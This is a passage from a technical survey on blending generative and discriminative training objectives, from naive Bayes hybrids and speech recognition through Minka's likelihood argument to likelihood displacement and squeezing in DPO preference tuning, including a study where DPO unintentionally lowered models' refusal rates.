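Here $x^r$ is the text of region $r$, $n_r$ is its number of words, and $\hat p$ is the naive Bayes estimate. In plain naive Bayes, a long body outweighs a short subject line even if the subject line is more informative. Dividing by $n_r$ prevents this and also counteracts double counting. In the earlier example of "free" and "prize", naive Bayes gave odds of 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. For an email with only those two words, $b_1$ is half of $\log 9$, which is $\log 3$, so $\theta_0=0$ and $\theta_1=1$ give the correct odds.

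The evidence $b_r$ comes from the same documents used to fit the region weights, so a document's own words would make its evidence look stronger than it would for a new document. Raina and colleagues therefore leave each document out of the word counts when they compute its $b_r$. They prove that the number of examples needed to fit the weights grows only with the logarithm of document length and vocabulary size, although it can grow exponentially with the number of regions, which was two in their work.

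On pairs of internet newsgroups, the hybrid had the lowest test error or close to it at every training size tested. Its confidence estimates improved even with a single region. For posts about atheism and religion, it could label more than 40 percent of the test set at 95 percent accuracy, while naive Bayes could not reach that accuracy on any share of it. However, Xue found in simulations that the hybrid can do worse than both naive Bayes and logistic regression.

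In this construction, unlike in the additive blends, the discriminative step never changes the word probabilities, so it cannot damage the generative model. But it can't improve that model either, and the few discriminative weights can correct only a few kinds of error.

### Smoothing in speech recognition

Speech recognition gave blending its hardest practical test. Recognizers of the 1990s and 2000s used hidden Markov models, generative models of the sound of an utterance given its words. Maximum likelihood training makes each recording probable given its correct transcript. Maximum mutual information (MMI) training instead maximizes the probability of the correct transcript given the recording:

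$$\log\frac{p_\theta(O|s^*)\,P(s^*)}{\sum_s p_\theta(O|s)\,P(s)},$$

where $O$ is the recording, $s^*$ the correct transcript and $P(s)$ the probability of a word sequence under a fixed language model. In practice, the sum in the denominator runs over a limited set of plausible transcripts. MMI therefore resembles a preference loss with many rejected answers for each chosen one.

The H-criterion, from 1988, is a fixed interpolation between maximum likelihood ($H=0$) and MMI ($H=1$). Povey and Woodland (2002) reported in *Minimum Phone Error and I-Smoothing for Improved Discriminative Training* that they had not found it to reduce errors on their large training sets, though it did help MMI training converge without overfitting. They proposed I-smoothing, which varies the strength of the maximum likelihood part with the amount of data. A recognizer contains many thousands of Gaussian components,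 each modeling a small region of sound. I-smoothing adds maximum likelihood statistics equivalent to $\tau$ data points to each component's discriminative statistics. With $\tau=50$, the added statistics make up half of the total for a component with 50 data points but only 1 percent for a component with 4,950.

Povey and Woodland tested it with a second discriminative criterion, minimum phone error, which rewards the expected accuracy of individual speech sounds. They trained on 68 hours of telephone conversations.

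| Training | Criterion on training data (higher is better) | Word error on training recordings | Word error on test recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.66 | 26.3% | 46.6% |
| Minimum phone error, no smoothing | 0.80 | 25.5% | 50.7% |
| Minimum phone error, $\tau=25$ | 0.81 | 20.0% | 43.1% |

The two discriminative models scored almost the same on the criterion they were trained on, but their test error differed by 7.6 percentage points. The unsmoothed model did worse than a model with no discriminative training. A mismatch between language models may explain this. Training used a simple language model that ignores word order, while the word errors in the table come from decoding with one that uses pairs of adjacent words. The unsmoothed model learned to tell transcripts apart under the first language model, but little of that carried over to the second, even on the training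 recordings. For MMI, smoothing cut test error by only about half a point.

Povey, Gales and colleagues, in *MMI-MAP and MPE-MAP for Acoustic Model Adaptation*, connect this practice to Bayesian statistics. A prior centered on the maximum likelihood estimates can be implemented just by altering the counts. Smoothing also remained in use after the field moved beyond hidden Markov models with Gaussian components. *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training* (2016) lists frame smoothing, which mixes in a loss on individual slices of sound, among the techniques that make discriminative training of deep networks effective. That added loss is also discriminative, so the later practice supports mixing in a simpler and more stable loss, but not necessarily a generative one.

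### One correct likelihood

Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, objects to the whole idea of training one model in two ways. A probabilistic model has only one correct likelihood, the probability it gives to all of the data. If someone maximizes $p(y|x,\theta)$ instead, Minka argues, they have not changed the training method but switched to a different model:

$$q(x,y\,|\,\theta,\theta') = p(y|x,\theta)\;p(x|\theta').$$

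This model has two sets of parameters of the same type: $\theta$, which predicts the label, and $\theta'$, which describes the inputs. If the prior treats them as independent, maximizing the joint likelihood splits into two separate problems, and $\theta$ gets the value discriminative training would find. If the prior forces $\theta=\theta'$, the model reduces to the original generative model. Discriminative training can therefore do better than generative training only because it drops the constraint that the two sets are equal, which reduces bias but increases uncertainty about the parameters.

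Lasserre, Bishop and Minka, in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, fill in the range between the extremes by choosing other priors. Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative? Getting the Best of Both Worlds*, give this example:

$$p(\theta,\theta')\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,p(\theta')\,\frac{1}{\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{\|\theta-\theta'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

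The smaller $\sigma$ is, the more closely it ties $\theta$ to $\theta'$. Unlabeled inputs affect $\theta'$ directly and affect $\theta$ only through this tie.

Bishop and Lasserre illustrate this with two classes of points in a plane. Each class forms a cloud stretched out horizontally, but the model assumes that the clouds are round. Each class has 200 training points, only two of them labeled. Pure generative training used all 400 points, but its round clouds fitted them badly, so it drew a class boundary at right angles to the correct one. Pure discriminative training used only the four labeled points, so it missed the shape of the clouds. Intermediate values of $\sigma$ gave the best test accuracy, both on these points and on photographs of eight kinds of object, with five labeled and 45 unlabeled training images of each kind.

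The setup of these experiments favors hybrids, because the discriminative method had almost no labels and could not use the unlabeled data. The results are good evidence that a wrong generative model can still extract something useful from unlabeled data, but they don't show that tying the generative and discriminative models together helps when labels are plentiful.

Druck and colleagues compared tied parameters with the multi-conditional objective in twelve experiments on text, with 5 to 25 labeled documents per class and up to 5,000 unlabeled ones. Mean accuracy was 66.1 percent for the multi-conditional objective, 64.0 for tied parameters and 60.9 for a discriminative classifier that used only the labeled documents. Naive Bayes fell from 47.9 to 43.9 percent when it also learned from the unlabeled documents. The hybrid results are probably too high, because Druck and colleagues chose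 the settings by test accuracy. Tied parameters did better on the simpler datasets. Druck and colleagues suggest that two sets of parameters give each component more freedom, because training one doesn't directly change the parameters of the other, but that this freedom also makes good settings harder to find. Agarwal and Daumé (2010), in *Exponential Family Hybrid Semi-Supervised Learning*, later generalized the tying prior and reported better results on several datasets.

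### Does a blend need a model behind it?

Bishop and Lasserre criticize the convex combination because it does not come from maximizing the distribution of any well-defined model. If the combination were a log-likelihood, its exponential, $p_\theta(y|x)\,p_\theta(x)^\lambda$, would sum to one over all outcomes. With $\lambda=0.5$ and two possible inputs, the sum is instead 1.41 if the model makes the inputs equally likely and 1.26 if it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing by the sum would fix this, but it would also change the objective, because the sum depends on the parameters.

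Xue reports that Bouchard replied in 2007 by constructing a joint distribution, a mixture, with the same maximum as the blend. With some probability the whole dataset comes from the generative model, and otherwise only the labels come from that model and the inputs come from some other distribution. This answers the objection formally, but not very convincingly. Setting the derivatives of the two objectives equal shows that the mixing probability generally has to depend on the dataset, so the model must be chosen after seeing the data.

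The objection matters less for estimation than it might seem, because Liang and Jordan's framework implies that a well-specified model has the right optimum under any positive weights. But the blend provides no way to infer its weight $\lambda$. For discrete inputs, $\log p_\theta(x)$ is never positive, so maximizing over $\lambda$ as if it were another parameter would always give zero. With a proper model, Bishop and Lasserre hoped to choose the strength of the tie by Bayesian methods from the training data alone, though they had only begun to investigate this.

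Their alternative also involves arbitrary choices. The prior measures distance between parameters, but two neural networks can compute identical probabilities with very different parameters. The alternative also doubles the number of parameters. In published comments on the paper, the statistician Stephen Fienberg suggested using a real subjective prior instead of introducing a likelihood that departs from the description of the phenomenon. Herbert Lee, also a statistician, noted that one could instead enlarge the model until it is close to reality, which makes the tradeoffs less clear. Lee's point applies well to language models, which are far more flexible than round Gaussian clouds.

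The derivation of Minka's construction is principled, but that doesn't mean the construction works better. It did slightly worse on average in the comparison by Druck and colleagues. The weight in a blend of losses is an engineering choice that only held-out results can justify.

### Better discrimination or a better density

People claim that hybrids discriminate better, because the generative term acts as a regularizer, and that they learn a better density, meaning that the model also describes the inputs well. Nearly all the evidence above, which consists of classification accuracy, accuracy/coverage curves and word error rates, concerns discrimination.

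The evidence about density is weaker. McCallum and colleagues generated two classes with four clusters each and fitted a model that allowed only two clusters per class. Joint likelihood training found clusters that were useless for telling the classes apart. Conditional training from 30 random starting points gave good boundaries, but the clusters varied widely and meant little. The multi-conditional objective gave good accuracy and sensible clusters. This illustration is suggestive, but it covers only one artificial dataset and doesn't measure held-out likelihood.

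More data also affects the two benefits differently. If training finds the true maximum of $\log p_\theta(y|x)+\lambda\log p_\theta(x)$, raising $\lambda$ never worsens the fit to the training inputs and never improves the fit to the training labels. Any gain in predicting labels must therefore come from less overfitting, so it should fade as labeled data grows, at least when measured by log loss. The gain in modeling the input density does not fade, because a misspecified model trained with $\lambda=0$ need not describe the inputs well, however much data is used.

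A weight that is best for one purpose may therefore be wrong for the other. Kelm and colleagues' value of 0.01 was best for classifying pixels, and they did not choose it to keep a good model of pixel features. Similarly, in preference tuning, a likelihood weight tuned for win rate may be too small to protect generative fidelity.

### Minka's construction for preference pairs

Minka's argument can be applied to preference data. What follows is a derivation from Minka's definitions and not a published result of Minka's. For a prompt $x$, somebody obtains two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a judge's verdict $c$ records which one is better. The verdict plays the role of the label and the pair plays the role of the input:

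$$q(y_1,y_2,c\,|\,x,\theta,\theta') = P_\theta(c\,|\,x,y_1,y_2)\;p_{\theta'}(y_1,y_2\,|\,x).$$

Let the first factor be the preference probability in DPO. For the second, suppose that both responses are independent samples from a language model $\pi_{\theta'}$. The negative log-likelihood of one pair is then the DPO loss on that pair, $\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)$, plus a likelihood term on each response:

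$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)-\log\pi_{\theta'}(y_w|x)-\log\pi_{\theta'}(y_l|x).$$

If the two parameter sets are independent, the solution for $\theta$ is ordinary DPO, and $\theta'$ is trained to imitate whatever produced the responses. If they are equal, the result is DPO plus a likelihood term on both responses, including the rejected one.

It is a strong assumption that the same distribution both generates the responses and, through its log-ratio to the reference model, predicts the judges' verdicts. That distribution is the optimum of the KL-regularized problem, so the responses would have to come from a model that was already perfectly tuned. If they came from the reference model instead, every log-ratio would be zero, which would imply that the judges chose at random.

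Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B, and $\beta=1$. The reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5 and supplies both responses in every pair. Judges pick A in 90 percent of the pairs that contain one of each. DPO alone gives A a probability of 0.9, and maximum likelihood on all the responses gives it 0.5. With the parameters tied, A gets 0.58, which matches neither the rate at which judges prefer A nor the rate at which the reference model produces it.

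Most blends in current use put the likelihood term only on the chosen response, and that corresponds to a different model of how the pair arose. Suppose the chosen response comes from $\pi_\theta$, the rejected one comes from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and somebody shuffles the two. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)+\pi_\theta(y_2|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)},$$

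which is exactly the DPO preference probability with $\beta=1$. The joint likelihood of the pair and the verdict is $\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$ times a factor that does not depend on $\theta$. For this model, then, DPO is discriminative training and ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses is generative training. A weighted average of the two losses is the blend of Bouchard and Triggs.

This gives the common recipe a stronger basis than one might expect, but the earlier condition on rejected responses still applies, and the example with A and B does not meet it. A makes up 70 percent of the chosen responses and 30 percent of the rejected ones, while the reference model produces it half the time. The likelihood term is therefore optimized when A has a probability of 0.70, and DPO when it has a probability of 0.9. Adding the two with equal weights moves the optimum to 0.77, and other weights can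 put it anywhere between 0.70 and 0.9.

A soft tie between the two parameter sets can also act as a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the responses in the pairs come from the reference model and there are enough of them, $\theta'$ can stay at the reference model's parameters. Bishop and Lasserre's prior then penalizes the squared distance between the tuned parameters and the reference parameters. This discourages changes that the comparisons don't support, including changes to responses that appear in no pair. It doesn't limit the KL divergence directly, since a small change in some parameters can alter the model's probabilities much more than a large change in others.

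## Why widening the margin can lower the probability of both answers

The DPO loss falls whenever the margin grows, which can happen even as the chosen response becomes less likely if the rejected response loses probability faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement, defined as a fall in the average log-probability of a dataset's chosen responses while the preference loss improves. In their most extreme runs, which trained Llama-3-8B on a single prompt, the probability of the chosen answer fell from 0.99 to 0.03.

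Both probabilities also fall on ordinary preference data. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on human comparisons of summaries. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both summaries fell on held-out pairs, and that of the rejected summary fell faster. Under some other losses both rose, so the model became more likely to produce the summaries people had rejected. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on both probabilities falling, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes it as a critical issue. The observation is fairly uncontroversial, but researchers disagree more about why it happens and where the lost probability goes.

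### How one training step moves both answers

Write $z_w$ and $z_l$ for the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ for their gradients. A gradient lists the slope of a quantity with respect to every parameter of the network, so moving the parameters along $s_w$ raises $z_w$ as fast as possible. If a loss $\mathcal{L}$ depends on the parameters only through $z_w$ and $z_l$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes them by

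$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(d_w s_w - d_l s_l),\qquad d_w=-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_w},\quad d_l=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_l}.$$

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the incentive-score decomposition. The model and data determine the two directions, and the choice of loss affects only their weights, $d_w$ and $d_l$. In DPO both weights equal $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the margin, so they shrink together as the margin grows.

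A small step changes $z_w$ by about $s_w\cdot\Delta\theta$, and likewise for $z_l$. Substituting the step gives

$$\Delta z_w \approx \eta\,\big(d_w\|s_w\|^2 - d_l\, s_w\!\cdot s_l\big),\qquad \Delta z_l \approx \eta\,\big(d_w\, s_w\!\cdot s_l - d_l\|s_l\|^2\big).$$

Yuan and colleagues derived these formulas for margin-based losses, and Chen and colleagues extended them to losses that score the two responses separately. In the formulas, $d_w\|s_w\|^2$ is the direct effect of training on the chosen response, and $-d_l\,s_w\cdot s_l$ is a side effect of training against the rejected one. Two answers to the same prompt usually share a language, a topic and many words, so $s_w\cdot s_l$ is usually positive, and making one answer less likely tends to make the other less likely too. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement.

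Suppose $s_w$ has length 1, $s_l$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so their inner product is $1\times 2\times 0.8=1.6$. The table gives the changes in units of the learning rate.

| $d_w$ | $d_l$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.4 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| 3 | 1 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

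With equal weights, as in DPO, the margin changes by $\|s_w-s_l\|^2$, which is never negative. DPO therefore reliably widens the margin, but in this example it does so by lowering the probability of both responses. Doubling the weight on the chosen response makes that response more likely but slows the margin's growth. In general, this tradeoff occurs exactly when equal weights would make the chosen response less likely, because each unit of $d_w$ adds $\|s_w\|^2-s_w\cdot s_l$ to the margin, and that quantity is then negative.

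With equal weights, the chosen response's probability falls only if the cosine exceeds $\|s_w\|/\|s_l\|$. This requires the rejected response to have the larger gradient, which Yuan and colleagues often observed. There are two likely reasons. A response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so long responses tend to have larger gradients. Unlikely tokens also tend to have larger gradients, and DPO makes the rejected response less likely, so the problem may get worse as training continues.

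### The weights that spare the chosen answer

Ideally a step would not lower the chosen response and would not raise the rejected one. Writing $\rho$ for the cosine and assuming it is positive, the two formulas show that this happens when

$$\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}.$$

Chen and colleagues call this range, which runs from 1.6 to 2.5 in the example, the disentanglement band. Both responses become less likely below the band and more likely above it. The upper limit is $1/\rho^2$ times the lower one, so the band narrows as the gradients become more alike. The limits differ by a factor of 1.56 when the cosine is 0.8, but only 1.11 when it is 0.95. If the cosine is zero or negative, any positive weights work.

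Losses differ in how their ratio of weights behaves during training. In this table, $\tilde z_w$ and $\tilde z_l$ are log-probabilities relative to the reference model, and $\lambda$ is the weight of a likelihood term on the chosen response.

| Loss | $d_w$ | $d_l$ | Ratio $d_w/d_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ | Always 1 |
| DPO plus a likelihood term | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)+\lambda$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ | Above 1, grows with the margin |
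| SimPO, which averages log-probability per token | $\frac{\beta}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\sigma(\cdot)$ | $\frac{\beta}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\sigma(\cdot)$ | Rejected length divided by chosen length |
| DIL-BCE, which scores each response separately | $\sigma(-\tilde z_w)$ | $\sigma(\tilde z_l)$ | Starts at 1, then adjusts |

A constant likelihood term can push the ratio above the band. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.05$, the ratio rises from 2 at a margin of 0 to 5.2 at a margin of 20, because the preference loss contributes much less at the larger margin. In the example above, that would take training from the middle of the band to well above it. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern with CPO, a margin loss with a likelihood term but no reference model. Its ratio often reached or exceeded the upper limit, and both probabilities rose.

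DIL-BCE starts with the same ratio as DPO, so in the example it also lowers the probability of both responses at first. But the rejected response falls faster, which shrinks its weight. If the gradients stayed constant, the ratio would enter the band once the rejected log-probability had fallen by about 0.7 and the chosen one by about 0.1. The chosen response would then begin to recover. Under DPO the ratio would stay at 1 and the chosen response would keep falling. A loss with separate terms can still leave the band, however, as DDRO did when Chen and colleagues used it on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

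### Reward calibration

Chen and colleagues use the band to correct existing losses with a method called reward calibration. Its target ratio is $r^*=\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$, the midpoint of the band on a logarithmic scale. If the loss's own ratio is $r$, the method multiplies the chosen response's weight by $\sqrt{r^*/r}$ and divides the rejected response's weight by the same factor. In the example, DPO's weights of 1 and 1 become 1.41 and 0.71. The chosen response then gains 0.28 and the rejected one loses 0.57. Yuan and colleagues had already suggested this ratio when they proposed scaling both gradients to equal length.

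Calculating exact gradient lengths would require a lot of extra computation through the whole network, so Chen and colleagues estimate them from the parameters nearest the output and smooth the estimates over training steps. This added about 3 percent to training time on Mistral 7B.

Calibration mostly worked as intended. Across two sizes of Pythia, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, it kept the ratio inside the band for more of training and usually preserved the probability of the chosen responses better. It is less clear whether this made the models better. The table gives average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, with fewer tests for Pythia than for the other models.

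| Model | Loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 26.9 | 28.8 |
| Pythia 2.8B | SimPO | 26.5 | 28.8 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DDRO | 29.6 | 28.3 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO, one epoch | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO, two epochs | 36.8 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | 44.8 | 45.3 |

The gain of 12 points on Mistral is misleading. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the uncalibrated model scored 22.7 percent on multiple-choice science questions and 11.7 percent on a harder knowledge test, both close to chance, yet it scored a normal 37.6 percent on school mathematics. The uncalibrated DDRO model had the same scores on both multiple-choice tests. These results look more like a failed run or a fault in the evaluation than gradual displacement. After two epochs, calibration made almost no difference.

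The Pythia results are more informative, but they don't show that staying in the band is what matters, because the best average on that model came from uncalibrated DDRO, which had left the band. The gain on Qwen is small compared with the standard errors of the individual tests, which go up to about 3 points. The best evidence of a practical benefit is a comparison of open-ended answers, judged by a language model, in which calibrated DPO on Pythia had a win rate of 70.6 percent against the baseline. The win rate for DIL-BCE, which already behaved well, was 51.4 percent. Chen and colleagues did not measure diversity or calibration in the sense of accurate confidence, and the band doesn't directly constrain responses outside the pair.

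### How far the formulas reach

The formulas for $\Delta z_w$ and $\Delta z_l$ are exact for an infinitely small step of gradient descent on one pair, but they don't determine where a whole training run ends, because the gradients change along the way. The probability of each response also changes when the model trains on other pairs. Razin and colleagues prove that other pairs can add to the fall even when their responses are quite different. Chen and colleagues' theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, but they trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter. They offer the formulas as a way to find the direction of the drift, not to predict exact trajectories.

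Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. When each response was a single word, the chosen one became more likely. When both responses continued with the word "sentiment", the chosen one became less likely, and it fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The cosine between the gradients also rose with the length of the shared ending, as the theory predicts, so it tracked how severe the displacement was. But the exact threshold failed to predict whether displacement would occur, because the measured gradients satisfied the condition for the chosen response to become more likely even when it became less likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose.

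Training on a preference pair can lower the probability of words that both responses share. Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.7 after "Negative". Training on the chosen response raises the score of "sentiment" in proportion to $1-0.9=0.1$, and training against the rejected response lowers it in proportion to $1-0.7=0.3$. To the extent that the network uses the same parameters in both places, the decrease outweighs the increase, and "sentiment" becomes less likely even after the correct label. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for pairs that differ in one word, assuming that the model predicts the shared ending better in the chosen response. They also compared gradients token by token and found that those of the two labels pointed in opposing directions, while those of some shared words had a cosine close to 1.

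### Similar answers and where their probability goes

Yuan and colleagues also prove that DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer if both answers are single tokens. Their theorem assumes that only the last layer of the network learns and that the model initially spreads its probability evenly over a set of candidates. Razin and colleagues found that DPO lowered the chosen answer's probability in language models that don't meet these assumptions. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, briefly fine-tuned each model to give the chosen answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the starting probability of the chosen token and its lowest value during training, averaged over ten prompts.

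| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
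| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. When the two answers were Yes and No, the probability went to versions of the chosen word that were capitalized differently or had a leading space, which hardly matters. When the two answers had similar meanings, much of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

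Their explanation involves the part of the network that Yuan and colleagues held fixed. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector $h$ and has a learned vector $W_v$ for each token $v$. A token's score is the inner product $W_v\cdot h$, and the softmax function converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. DPO on a single-token pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{chosen}}-W_{\text{rejected}}$. This most increases the scores of tokens whose vectors point in that direction, and the chosen token may not be among them.

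As an invented example, suppose No, Never and Yes lie at −1, −2 and 1 on a line from disagreement to agreement. Their starting probabilities are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, due to other directions that this preference pair does not affect. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves $h$ in the direction $-1-(-2)=1$, toward agreement. If $h$ moves by 2, the score of No falls by 2, that of Never falls by 4 and that of Yes rises by 2. The new probabilities are about 0.13 for No, 0.001 for Never and 0.86 for Yes. No was 17 times as likely as Never and is now 126 times as likely, so the preference loss has improved a lot, but the model now usually answers Yes. In a real network, training also changes the token vectors, which partly counteracts this effect.

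For longer responses, Razin and colleagues prove that the change also depends on inner products between hidden vectors at different positions in the two responses. Their theorem gives each inner product a coefficient between −2 and 2, and in the models and datasets they checked most coefficients were positive. Setting them all to 1 gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2,$$

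where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. This has the same form as the condition for DPO to lower the chosen response, $s_w\cdot s_l-\|s_w\|^2>0$, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. It is much cheaper to compute, since it needs only one pass over the data and no gradients.

The theorems behind the score concern the instantaneous change in probability and treat hidden vectors as free parameters, although in a real network they all depend on shared weights. The score's usefulness therefore has to be tested empirically. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. Edit distance, the number of changes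 needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. This fits the earlier argument about gradient length, but it also means that the raw score partly measures response length.

### The fall in refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for catastrophic displacement in a realistic setting. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model generated two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both had the same label, a reward model picked the better one. Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for more than 70 percent of the prompts.

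DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 percent, and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. This resembles the case of No and Never, because the loss contrasted two refusals and probability moved to answers that complied. The usual tradeoff between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop, since no part of the training rewarded helpfulness.

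Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made refusal rates rise instead of fall. Training on fewer pairs would not by itself explain the rise. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs worked about as well. Keeping all the pairs and adding a likelihood term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less. The high-scoring pairs mostly contained two refusals or two non-refusals, and training on either kind alone was enough to make refusal rates fall.

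This is strong evidence that displacement can reverse the intended effect of training, but the setting made this reversal unusually likely. The prompts came from one benchmark, and most pairs contrasted nearly equivalent answers. Razin and colleagues do not claim that such failures are universal, and they note that DPO has often improved general instruction following.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a different account of where the probability goes, based on the softmax. Training against a token lowers its score and raises the scores of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gain the most. The table shows one step on four tokens, using a deliberately large learning rate of 1 and treating the scores themselves as the parameters.

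| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| After a step against D | 0.890 | 0.087 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| After a step against A | 0.743 | 0.198 | 0.047 | 0.011 |

D started with a probability of only 0.01, yet A gains 0.09, mostly from B and C, which were not in the training example. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Training against A, by contrast, spreads probability over the other three tokens. On this account, the harm comes mainly from rejected responses that already have a low probability under the model, which are more common in data from people or other models than in on-policy data.

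Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a single softmax prediction, training against a token makes it less likely and makes the most likely of the other tokens more likely. They also describe two trends: other unlikely tokens usually lose probability, and the effect is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated or the rejected token is very unlikely.

These results cover only the downward push on the rejected response, but DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, the two pushes cancel exactly on every other token's score. The chosen token's score rises, the rejected token's score falls by the same amount, and squeezing does not occur. Once two longer responses diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different text, so the cancellation is incomplete. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated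 for whole responses and leave detailed analysis to future work. The evidence for squeezing in realistic DPO therefore comes from measurements.

They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs, and tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and ChatGPT's paraphrases of both became less likely. The log-probabilities of the paraphrased chosen responses fell faster than those of the originals. So the lost probability did not simply move to other wordings of the chosen responses, at least not to the ones they tested.

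To find out where the lost probability went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's likeliest next token at every position in each chosen response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. In ordinary fine-tuning, the log-probability of the chosen response itself had risen only from −130 to −90. The model's predictions therefore became much more concentrated, as the squeezing account predicts. However, each prediction follows the chosen text rather than the model's own earlier choices, so the sum is not the log-probability of a response the model would write. Eight epochs is also a long run, and these models are small by current standards.

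Their counterintuitive remedy was to fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the rejected responses would be more likely when DPO began lowering their probability. This made the model slightly worse before DPO, when it had a win rate of 47 percent against the standard procedure according to both ChatGPT and Claude. After four epochs of DPO, the win rate was 69 percent according to ChatGPT and 60 percent according to Claude. Squeezing was also weaker, since other responses lost probability more slowly. The experiment supports the account, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the two judges differed by 9 to 14 points after DPO.

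*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that already have a small loss but still contribute a large and noisy gradient. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) separates three patterns that can occur together: both responses become less likely, probability concentrates on confident outputs, and regions that were already unlikely are disproportionately suppressed. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on freshly sampled responses, and adds a score meant to identify harmful tokens before each update. Training on fresh samples therefore does not remove the need to control negative gradients.

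Squeezing and the similarity of the two answers are separate mechanisms, although Ren and Sutherland consider their conclusions consistent with those of Razin and colleagues. In the single-token runs, the chosen token usually started as by far the most likely, with a probability of up to 0.99. If squeezing were the main cause, that token should have gained probability, but it lost some in all six pairings in the table, and more than half of it in the four with OLMo and Llama. The refusal experiment also used on-policy responses, for which the squeezing account predicts less harm. The similarity of the two answers explains both results better. Squeezing better explains why predictions become more concentrated over long training on responses the model didn't generate.

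## The view that the margin is enough

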